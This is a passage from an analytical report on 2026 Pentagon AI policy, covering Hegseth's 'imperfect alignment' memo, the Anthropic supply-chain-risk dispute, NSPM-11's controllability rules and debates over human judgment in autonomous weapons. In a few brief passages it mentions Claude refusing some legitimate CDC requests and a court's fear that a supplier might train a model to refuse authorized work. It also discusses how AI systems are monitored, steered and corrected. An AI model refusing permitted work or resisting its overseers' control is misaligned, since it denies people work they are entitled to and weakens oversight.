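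The Board can waive the four-month test only if no law requires it. The laws Courtney lists, from the defense act of December 2025, mostly require the Pentagon to write policies and set up bodies, including a team to develop testing procedures for AI models. They do not require a specific test for a particular swarm. The rule that test data must be independent of the company's training data comes from a Pentagon manual, so the Board could apparently waive it.

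Directive 3000.09 is a harder case. It is also an internal Pentagon rule, so the words "non-statutory requirements" literally cover it. Hegseth also outranks the deputy secretary who signed the directive, and his memo is more recent. But he did not mention the directive, which has its own procedure for exceptions. Any of four named officials, including Michael, may ask the deputy secretary to waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A general grant of power does not normally displace a specific procedure it does not mention. Letting the Board waive the review would also allow Michael's office to set aside a decision that he is supposed to share with two other officials.

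The directive's exception also covers only the senior review, not the testing rules. On a literal reading of the memo, the Board could therefore waive tests that the directive does not let the deputy secretary waive. Hegseth seems unlikely to have intended this, but nothing in the memo rules it out.

The legal question may never come up in practice, because the Board can refer a case to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, who already has the power to waive the review. The memo could change how readily he uses that power. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war", and on that assumption almost any military need is urgent. Hegseth did not require the Board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may not learn how it settles such cases. Defense One warned that commanders might interpret the old human-control policy in different ways or ignore it, because it had been neither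 rescinded nor reaffirmed. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that Trump ordered a review and update of the directive in June 2026.

### "Imperfect alignment"

Hegseth justified these measures by writing that the Pentagon must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...".

Hegseth offered almost no evidence for this claim, which comes shortly after his assertion that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He did not name a country that is catching up, a battle lost to slow software or an acceptable accident rate. He also wrote that the United States already leads its adversaries in adopting military AI, which ought to make a few months of extra testing less risky. A supporter could answer that a lead in this field can vanish within a year, but Hegseth did not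 make that argument in the memo.

In AI research, a system is aligned if it does what its designers or users intend. A misaligned one might follow an instruction to the letter in a way nobody wanted, or pursue some other goal. If the memo uses the word in this sense, Hegseth was accepting that some military AI will not do quite what commanders want. That is partly realism, because nobody can build a perfectly aligned model and the Pentagon would never field any AI if it waited for one.

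Hegseth set no limit on how imperfect alignment could be. Speed probably should take priority for a chatbot that drafts supply requests, where imperfect alignment means a bad paragraph, but in a swarm it could mean an attack on the wrong column of vehicles. Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to stop or ask for input when it cannot attack as intended. That rule is in effect an alignment standard, and Hegseth did not explain how his sentence fits with it.

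"Alignment" could also have its ordinary office meaning. Elsewhere in the memo, Hegseth describes his strategy as "aligned with" the AI Action Plan and orders that existing guidance "aligns with" his directives. "Imperfect alignment" might then mean that offices have not finished coordinating, which is a much milder thing to accept. The technical sense seems likelier in a document about the newest AI models, whose makers often use the word that way, but both readings are possible.

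Suppliers also use alignment training to instill values and limits, and Hegseth opposed some of them. Under the memo heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" and ordered that contracts allow "any lawful use". In the speech, he redefined responsible AI as "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department. A targeting model could meet that definition and still be too unreliable to use.

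### The Pentagon's case for urgency

Officials made a better argument outside the memo. Hegseth told his audience in Texas that the Pentagon had been running "a peacetime science fair" while its potential adversaries ran "a wartime arms race". He complained that the old way of developing technology assumes progress is linear (The Washington Times, 2026). If a purchase takes five years and the technology changes every few months, troops get old tools even if the purchase goes to plan. Stanley made the same point about programs before Project Maven, the 2017 effort to analyze drone video with AI, saying they too often delivered equipment that was "obsolete upon arrival" or solved the wrong problem.

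Stanley's main evidence was Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. He testified that within weeks the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform helped US forces strike more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting times "from days into seconds". In the same statement, he said that synchronizing targeting across the region took hours instead of weeks, so the two figures probably measure different steps. In Iraq and Afghanistan, analysts had searched drone footage by hand, and Stanley described sixteen-hour days spent watching it.

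He also told Congress that firing a multimillion-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is a losing trade, whereas Ukraine makes millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000, and adapts them as the fighting changes. He cited estimates that the Chinese state has invested $150 billion to $300 billion in the energy and computing behind AI, compared with tens of billions in coordinated federal investment in the United States. In office work, the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to produce a set of operations orders in about six weeks instead of the usual nine to twelve months, an official said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*.

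This is a strong case that the old process was too slow. Delay also endangers soldiers when it leaves them without a working defense against drones, however thorough the paperwork. But it does not establish the comparison in Hegseth's sentence. Stanley reported how many targets US forces struck but not how many they struck by mistake, and imperfect alignment would produce such mistakes. Maven is also weak evidence for moving fast, because by Stanley's account it took seven years of work, with engineers sitting beside analysts to learn how they make decisions.

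### The July demonstrations

The first demonstrations were due by July 9, 2026. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) reports that in May an official named GenAI.mil as the one project already rolled out. GenAI.mil predates the memo. Stanley testified the same month that his office had "launched" all seven projects.

Agent Network, one of the combat projects, launched in June, but the announcement described its purpose and did not report trial results. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* (2026) reports that the CDAO picked 25 companies for the second Crucible of Swarm Forge, another combat project, scheduled for June 22–26 at Camp Blanding. Lockheed Martin later wrote that it had demonstrated swarm software for both attack and defense there.

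In August, the Potomac Officers Club published a status report that gave the aims of Ender's Foundry, Open Arsenal and Project Grant but no other details about them. The two intelligence projects may have held their demonstrations in secret.

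## The dispute over "any lawful use" of commercial AI models

In the January 2026 strategy memo, Hegseth also ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Department of War contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8. He told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy is the part of a contract that lists what customers may not do with a supplier's AI model.

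Under the new clause, a supplier can warn the Pentagon that its model is bad at a task but cannot forbid its use for that task. The remaining limits come from the law and the chain of command. This matters for human control because a supplier's terms can be stricter than Directive 3000.09, which permits autonomous weapons after a senior review. Anthropic had stricter terms, and its refusal to drop them led to a public break with the Pentagon and two lawsuits.

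### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude language models since 2024, and Claude was the first of the most advanced commercial models to run on classified networks, according to *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic let the military use Claude in ways ordinary customers could not, including for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But its terms always banned "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The order has the fullest public account of the dispute.

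The Pentagon's demand predated Hegseth's memo. In fall 2025, while the two sides were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Starting on December 4, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, exchanged emails and draft contract language for three months.

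Amodei's main argument against autonomous weapons, which he made to Michael, was that Claude was not yet reliable enough for such work, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He wrote that the limits came from knowing how the models fail, not from "second-guessing" the military's expertise. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI enables things that "existing law was not written to address". The company also objected on moral grounds, saying that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

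Sean Parnell, the Pentagon's spokesman, said in February that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and did not want autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as WFMD quoted him. Officials objected instead to a company having the final say. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Michael later gave the court an example, declaring that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits.

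Parnell's statement left the Pentagon a lot of discretion. If launching a swarm counts as "human involvement", the statement did not rule out even the autonomous attack drones that Swarm Forge sought a month later. Anthropic's ban might well have kept Claude out of those drones.

### When the designation happened

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label officials usually reserve for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on February 26, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

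News reports differ on when the designation came. The Associated Press's Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, puts it in February, and Lawfare's Parloff (2026), in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, in March. The reason is that Hegseth announced it before his staff had done the paperwork:

- On February 27, at 3:47 p.m., Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing the Pentagon to designate the company. He added that no military contractor could do any business with it, effective immediately.
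- On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons.
- On March 3, Hegseth signed the formal determination.
- On March 4, Anthropic received the notice, which bore the previous day's date.
- On March 5, the Pentagon's chief information officer told offices to remove Claude within 180 days. (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives March 6 for this order.)

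The formal designation dates from March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic a hostile party and an unacceptable threat to national security.

### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had relied on two laws about supply chains, and challenges to them go to different courts. Anthropic filed both cases on March 9.

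In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that Trump and Hegseth had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not fit the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system.

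Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". By August the government had largely abandoned that claim. After delivering a model, Anthropic cannot change it, shut it down or see what the Pentagon asks it to do. This also made the disputed limits weak, because Anthropic could not enforce its ban on autonomous warfare through the software or directly check whether the Pentagon was complying.

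Lin accepted that the Pentagon may buy from any supplier it likes, but she objected to the punishment. She did not rule on who should set limits for military AI.

The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., heard the other case, which was brought under a 2018 law. On April 8 it declined to suspend the designation. It weighed one company's finances against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it ruled two to one for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that officials "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing work they considered authorized and necessary. Unlike Lin, the majority thought the Pentagon had designated the company for refusing contract terms, not for its speech,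 according to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026).

The judges were partly considering different risks. Lin considered the model the Pentagon already had, which Anthropic could not alter. At the May hearing, Katsas considered the model the military would need three months later, which would be "totally different from the AI of today", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Anthropic would train that model and could shape its behavior before delivery. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

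Katsas's worry is reasonable in principle, because a company can train its model to refuse requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new version before approving it, but tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare situations.

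But this applies to every supplier. The government conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Hegseth's 30-day deadline for deploying new models makes unwanted behavior harder to catch, whether or not the company intended it.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude and bar it from defense work. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials already expected to move all classified AI work to other models by that month. MeriTalk reported that since the courts first split in April, Anthropic has been able to work with other agencies, and defense contractors may use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

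On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of "hostility or bad motive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, faulted the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted from three earlier cases that it would probably agree to a rehearing. The designation under the 2018 law stands unless the full court intervenes.

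### What other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, which reportedly included a "safety layer". In a memo to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the layer "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. He was writing about a competitor that had just gained from his company's loss. If the layer is software that screens requests, it could block a forbidden use, which Anthropic's terms could not do. Its value would depend on who controls the settings and whether it must allow anything the Pentagon considers lawful.

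Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon's many other suppliers had "never raised" Anthropic's concerns. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). It had also signed classified deals with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*. If officials followed the January order, contracts with all these companies now contain the "any lawful use" clause, and none of the companies can forbid the use of its model in a lawful autonomous weapon. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

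One company's refusal delays a military use but doesn't prevent it, as long as some suppliers agree. By its own schedule, the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude in classified work. In June 2026 Trump further strengthened the Pentagon's position through NSPM-11, which bars suppliers from disabling deployed models without permission and lets agencies end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the administration's policy (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

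### Should a supplier set limits on lawful military action?

The main argument against Anthropic is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander in chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, made the practical argument that "operational uncertainty" arises when an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses. For example, a headquarters that ran five companies' models under five usage policies would have to keep track of which model it could use for each task.

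These arguments work better against moral limits than against technical ones. A truck maker can state a maximum load without being accused of claiming a veto over the army. Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was partly a technical limit of this kind, set by the people who knew most about how Claude fails. But the army can test a truck itself and overload it in an emergency, whereas Anthropic wanted the Pentagon to ask first. A ban that ended once Claude passed an agreed test would have met much of the objection.

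The two sides also agreed on more than their public statements suggest. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, "makes military decisions". Thayer accepted that a company may "decline its business". A supplier that refuses a contract and leaves takes no authority from commanders, and Anthropic had offered to leave. On this narrower point Anthropic has the better case, because the Pentagon could have protected its authority by buying from someone else. CCIA, a technology trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors generally now face more uncertainty about what makes them a "risk".

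### Is "lawful" a sufficient limit?

For autonomous weapons, "lawful" is a loose standard. The general laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm, but do not specify how often a machine may be wrong. Directive 3000.09 is more detailed, but the Pentagon can rewrite it, and a use that breaches it is not necessarily illegal. A supplier bound by "any lawful use" might therefore have to permit something that the Pentagon's own reviewers would reject.

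A military lawyer cannot judge whether an attack by an autonomous weapon is lawful without some idea of how often the model misidentifies targets. That information comes from testing, and the January memo gives program managers reasons to shorten it. If a supplier learned that its model confused ambulances with army trucks, it could tell the Pentagon, but the "any lawful use" clause would not let it forbid the use while engineers fixed the fault.

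Parnell and Amodei disagreed about how far existing law restricts surveillance. Parnell said mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. If so, the Pentagon had little reason to object to Anthropic's ban on it, unless officials feared a dispute over what counts as "mass". Amodei said the law has gaps, in which case "any lawful use" would permit any surveillance those gaps leave legal.

Seventeen former officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, raised both uses in an October brief supporting a rehearing. Vincent quotes their complaint that the Pentagon had not explained why it needed the surveillance capability, "much less how it could exercise it lawfully". They added that the Pentagon had not reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to follow international law. It is fair to ask how a general-purpose language model could meet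 that commitment when its maker considers it unready. But the criticism goes too far if it means that such weapons are always illegal, since one that attacks only warships in an empty stretch of sea could probably comply.

Anthropic's limits would have done only a little to prevent escalation. They barred Claude from attacking on its own but allowed it to rank targets for an officer to approve. The "any lawful use" standard does less to prevent it, because it also permits legal strikes that could start a war.

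## The June 2026 presidential memorandum and the rewriting of the autonomous weapons directive

On June 5, 2026, President Trump made faster adoption of AI the policy of every national security agency, including the intelligence services. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) replaced NSM-25, Biden's memorandum on the same subject. It also required Hegseth to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, within 90 days, by September 3. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so as far as outsiders can tell, the 2023 text still applies.

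### The four pillars

Trump blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption and for making the military dependent on single suppliers. Competitors, he wrote, were meanwhile using autonomous technologies "with little regard for appropriate human oversight". His own policy has four "pillars":

- Adoption: agencies must find missions where AI would help, remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
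- Adaptation: they should use commercial or open-source AI from a range of suppliers, and customize it or build their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.
- Assurance: AI must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", it must pass rigorous testing, and no supplier may be able to switch it off.
- Accountability: agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and commanders and agency heads answer for this.

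Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift from prioritizing governance to prioritizing speed. That description fits the first pillar better than the third. In January, Hegseth had written that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". But Trump ordered agencies to ensure that their AI is steerable and controllable, with no exception for urgent cases.

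Trump did not rank the pillars, however, so an official can cite adoption to skip a test even if a tester objects on assurance grounds. The outcome depends on who decides whether the test is an "unnecessary" barrier.

The obligations that commanders must answer for under the accountability pillar concern Americans' speech, privacy and other civil liberties. The pillar has no rule about who answers for an attack by an autonomous weapon. The public text of NSPM-11 also does not mention escalation, nuclear weapons or human judgment.

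### What "controllable" and "steerable" mean

Trump defined controllability as the ability to monitor how a system works and what results it produces, and to "take corrective action as needed". He did not specify who must monitor the system or how quickly they must act.

On a strict reading, an attack drone that loses its radio link soon after launch isn't controllable, because nobody can watch it or call it back. On a loose reading it could be, because officers could study what it hit the next day and have engineers retrain the software, which is also corrective action. The 2023 Department of Defense directive is more exact about weapons that a person supervises, requiring that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Only a time limit of that sort would help if two sides' machines had begun firing at each other.

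Steerability means being able to shape a system's "internal behavior" so that it pursues chosen objectives, which is close to what AI researchers call alignment. The definition doesn't specify whose objectives, although agencies will presumably take it to mean the government's. A company that trains a model to refuse certain attacks has steered it successfully, but has also made it harder for the Pentagon to steer.

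The White House had conceded in its 2025 AI Action Plan that the inner workings of the most advanced systems are "poorly understood", so nobody can yet promise full steerability. Trump set no minimum level, but he told agencies to prioritize research on all four qualities.

The definition of robustness may be the most useful one for preventing an accidental war. It covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", whereas the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for testing within a system's defined uses. The first hours of a war would probably produce situations that no designer had planned for, but the definition does not specify which unplanned situations to test.

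### New rules for suppliers

Under the assurance pillar, agencies must make sure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block the use of an AI system that troops depend on. They must also make sure that no one can materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

The "any lawful use" clause removes only a supplier's right to forbid a military use. NSPM-11 goes further and is meant to remove the supplier's practical ability to prevent one. Anthropic may already have met this requirement at the Pentagon, because it could not alter or shut down Claude after delivery. The rule matters more for models that a company runs on its own computers, because the company can cut off a customer. It is unclear whether a company that trains a model to refuse some tasks has kept a "capability to prevent use".

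The rule makes sense in wartime, when a unit cannot lose its software mid-operation. It also leaves any emergency stop to the government. If a supplier found that an update made its model confuse trucks with missile launchers, it could warn the Pentagon but would need approval to withdraw or repair the model. Trump set no procedure or deadline for responding to such a warning.

The president also ordered agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The order covers subcontracts too. Agencies may terminate for default, when the supplier has failed to perform, or for convenience, which requires no fault. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects the pillars to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*,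 2026).

Trump did not name Anthropic or define a "pattern". Because all four pillars count, a company could in theory lose its contracts as easily for repeatedly delivering unreliable models as for repeatedly refusing military work.

An agency can exempt a company for up to a year, for instance to meet an operational need or test its products. The agency's head must then report the exemption in writing to two of the president's advisers within 30 days. NSPM-11 does not require such a report when an official shortens a weapon's testing.

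### Testing methods and the classified annex

Trump gave the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating national security AI. Two White House officials would review the methods before any publication. A separate plan for computing facilities, due in September, was to include an AI test range if Congress provided the money. The range resembles the "virtual proving ground" in the 2025 Action Plan.

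The Pentagon's share of the work on testing methods went to the director of the National Security Agency, whose staff specialize in intercepting communications and protecting networks. They are well placed to detect whether an enemy has stolen a model or tampered with its data, but a secure model can still mistake a fishing boat for a patrol craft. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation oversees the standards for realistic weapons tests. Trump gave that official no specific role in the new methods, although the Pentagon could still consult the office.

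Trump also promised a classified annex within 90 days to deal with "sensitive national security issues". It could contain rules on nuclear command, cyberattacks or autonomous weapons, so the government may have policies on subjects that the public text leaves out.

### What lapsed with NSM-25

One sentence near the middle of the memorandum "rescinds and replaces" NSM-25 "and associated guidance". Trump did not list the guidance. The clearest candidate is the framework that the White House issued alongside NSM-25 in October 2024, which held most of the actual rules. On that reading, these requirements lapsed on June 5:

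| Biden-era rule | Nearest equivalent in the public text of NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Keep a human in the loop for actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons | None |
| Do not track people solely for exercising constitutional rights | A ban on "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" |
| Do not estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight | None specific to casualties; a general requirement to test AI |
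| For "high-impact" uses, carry out a risk assessment, realistic testing and, where practicable, independent evaluation | A general requirement to test AI, with a governance policy to follow |
| Monitor nine listed kinds of risk | No list |
| Follow the Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI | None |

The replacement still covers surveillance, but its rule is weaker than the old ban, which applied even to tracking that was legal. The new rule depends on existing law and authorizations, so it leaves open any legal gaps like those Anthropic's chief executive had worried about.

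The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review also states the nuclear rule, in almost the same words. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) quotes the review's sentence as the one exception to a general absence of "in the loop" requirements. NSPM-11 neither rescinds that review nor allows a machine to make nuclear decisions. Trump removed one written statement of the rule, but that is weak evidence that he wanted to change the practice.

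The old rules ended at once, but the White House budget office and an interagency committee on national security systems had 90 days to produce the replacement governance policy. In the meantime, agencies had the four pillars, the law and whatever internal rules they had kept. Trump wanted the new policy to match the rules for civilian agencies as closely as was appropriate. Civilian agencies do not carry out strikes, so the drafters of the new policy would have to add any rules specific to targeting.

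Directive 3000.09 remains in force because the Pentagon issued it before NSM-25 and Trump ordered it updated rather than repealed. The five ethical principles of 2020 also remain part of the directive, even though Hegseth redefined responsible AI in January. The Political Declaration still exists as a voluntary international text, but the framework's instruction for US agencies to follow it no longer applies.

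### The order to update Directive 3000.09

Trump wanted the update to make adoption "deliberate" and to keep AI systems within the chain of command. It also had to fit the four pillars. He did not tell Hegseth whether to keep the directive's central standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The senior review is probably the part of the directive most at risk, because officials in a hurry could easily call its two rounds of approval an unnecessary barrier. The testing rules should be at less risk, since the assurance pillar also requires rigorous testing. Senator Gallego (2026), a Democrat, warned Hegseth that a rushed revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office wrote the 2023 version, was less worried. He told the news site NOTUS that the military has its own reasons to want reliable weapons.

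Trump also ordered a review of the directive every year. Pentagon directives normally need one every ten years, which is far too slow for AI. But if the rules change every year, designers could satisfy one version at their weapon's first review and face another at its second.

No successor to the 2023 directive has been published, so a clause-by-clause comparison is not possible. Just Security still described the update as "pending" in late July. Hegseth may be late, or he may have signed a text that the Pentagon has not released. Officials cleared the 2023 directive for public release, but Trump did not require them to release the new one. If the Pentagon missed the deadline, nobody can sue to enforce it, because NSPM-11 creates no rights against the government.

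Missing the deadline would not cancel the 2023 directive. That directive expressly cancels the 2012 version on its first page, and nothing in NSPM-11 suspends the 2023 text while officials work on its replacement. Unless an unpublished revision exists, program managers must therefore still follow the standard of human judgment, the testing rules and the two rounds of senior review. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) notes that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the review to specific weapons, which makes it hard to check how the rules are followed.

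The Pentagon is building an organization that the 2023 directive does not provide for. According to Vincent, Hegseth wants the planned Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities", and officials aim to nominate its commander by January 7, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, they expect Hegseth to delegate powers he already has.

The directive applies to every part of the Pentagon, so it would cover the new command. But only the military services, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies have to design weapons to allow human judgment, test them and submit them for review. If the new command buys its own weapons, someone will have to give it those duties too.

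### "A human is always in the loop"

In June, while the update to the directive was pending, an unnamed Pentagon official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that department policy includes "ensuring a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, according to Directive 3000.09, "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

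The directive contains no such requirement. It does not use the phrase "in the loop", and Horowitz wrote in 2025 that his office left the phrase out on purpose. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that needs no operator after activation, which is close to the opposite of the official's description.

Horowitz illustrates the difference with collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that the Air Force is developing to fly alongside piloted fighters. A human pilot is meant to oversee any use of force. Horowitz imagines a second generation that commanders could send into a war zone to find and attack enemy bombers without that oversight.

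If the Pentagon required a human to approve each attack, the jet would have to send data on what its software identified as a bomber to a controller and wait. The controller might notice that the aircraft was an airliner and refuse. But if the enemy jammed the radio link, the jet could not receive approval and so could not fire.

Under the directive, a commander could decide before takeoff to authorize attacks on enemy bombers in a certain area between 2 and 6 a.m. Testers would already have shown that the software recognizes those bombers, and the senior officials would have approved the system. The jet could then find a bomber and fire without asking anyone. Horowitz considers this human judgment because a commander made an informed decision to use force and remains responsible for it.

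Now suppose the two governments agree to a ceasefire at 3 a.m. A controller in the loop would refuse every later attack. A jet under the directive's standard could receive a recall order if its link worked. If jamming had cut the link, the jet might keep attacking bombers until 6 a.m., because its commander's limits still allowed it. Those limits reduce the danger, but the commander had to choose them before knowing about the ceasefire.

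The strict rule also has a serious disadvantage. The Pentagon expects to lose reliable communications in a war in the Pacific, and a jet that needs permission for each shot would be least useful then, when commanders would most need it. This is a good argument for the directive's standard, but also a reason not to call that standard "a human in the loop."

If "always in the loop" means that a person approves each target, the official's claim conflicts with the automatic mode of the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that protects Navy ships and has been in service since 1980. A person normally controls the gun, but when too many missiles or aircraft approach at once, the operator can switch it to the automatic mode, which engages them faster than any person could. The Navy has used the Phalanx against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea.

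The official may have meant something broader. Horowitz distinguishes between the tactical level, where a weapon attacks a particular target, and the operational level, where a commander approves a mission and sends forces to carry it out. A human is always responsible at the operational level. "Critical operational decisions" could refer to that level, which would make the first part of the statement defensible. But many readers will take it as a promise about individual attacks, and the sentence about a "human operator" makes that reading more likely.

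Because of this confusion, lawmakers may think they already have a safeguard that the Pentagon never adopted. Horowitz found that many people inside the Pentagon believed the directive banned autonomous weapons altogether, and he argued that this belief was holding back useful programs. A program manager who fields a weapon that chooses its own targets may contradict the official's statement without violating the directive.

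Human approval can also mean very little in practice, because an officer can give it after a hurried review or on the basis of outdated data. NOTUS reported that Claude helped to organize 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, although different officers could have reviewed them at the same time. Early in the same war, US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school labeled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data.

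### Proposals for new definitions

The directive covers weapon systems, so software that recommends targets to a person mostly falls outside it. In *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington research institute CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande propose expanding the definition of an autonomous weapon system beyond the drone or missile that strikes to include "the software that commands one and directs the force". The test would still be whether the system can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

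Bondar and Mande's argument starts from the directive's definition, which depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. If software assigns targets to a hundred drones and controls when they attack, a reviewer who examines only a drone will miss the important decisions. They add that NSPM-11 applies "controllability" to AI systems in general, so a directive that covers only munitions would not fit Trump's policy.

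The proposal's main justifications are accountability and military advantage, but it would also help limit escalation. A review of the controlling software could examine how a whole force reacts when an enemy fires, which no test of a single drone can show.

Its scope is unclear, however. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would then cover any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is much broader than their definition. The Pentagon's Agent Network, which officials say does not select or strike targets, would fall outside the definition but probably inside this broader description.

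The wider version could slow adoption considerably. The directive requires a new senior review when an approved weapon's algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Hegseth wants new commercial models ready for use within 30 days of release. If targeting software counted as a weapon, each new model might need its own review. Bondar and Mande want the Pentagon to move faster, but they do not discuss this potential delay. They argue for urgency partly on the grounds that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems", but earlier in the paper they write that nobody has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone.

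Noah Tan, writing in Just Security, proposed the more modest step of tightening the existing definitions without overhauling them, because Tan thinks officials and commentators routinely confuse the terms. Horowitz would leave the definitions alone and have officials talk about human judgment and responsibility instead of "in", "on" and "out" of the loop. That would make official statements more accurate, but "appropriate" would remain undefined, and outsiders would still not know how much human judgment the Pentagon considers enough for a particular weapon.

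The Pentagon could settle some of this without a new directive, because the 2023 text already lets the under secretary for policy issue guidance on how to apply it. That guidance could specify whether software that assigns targets to a swarm counts as part of the weapon, and what a commander must know before sending out a jet that may lose contact.

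## Congress and the rule of human control over nuclear weapons

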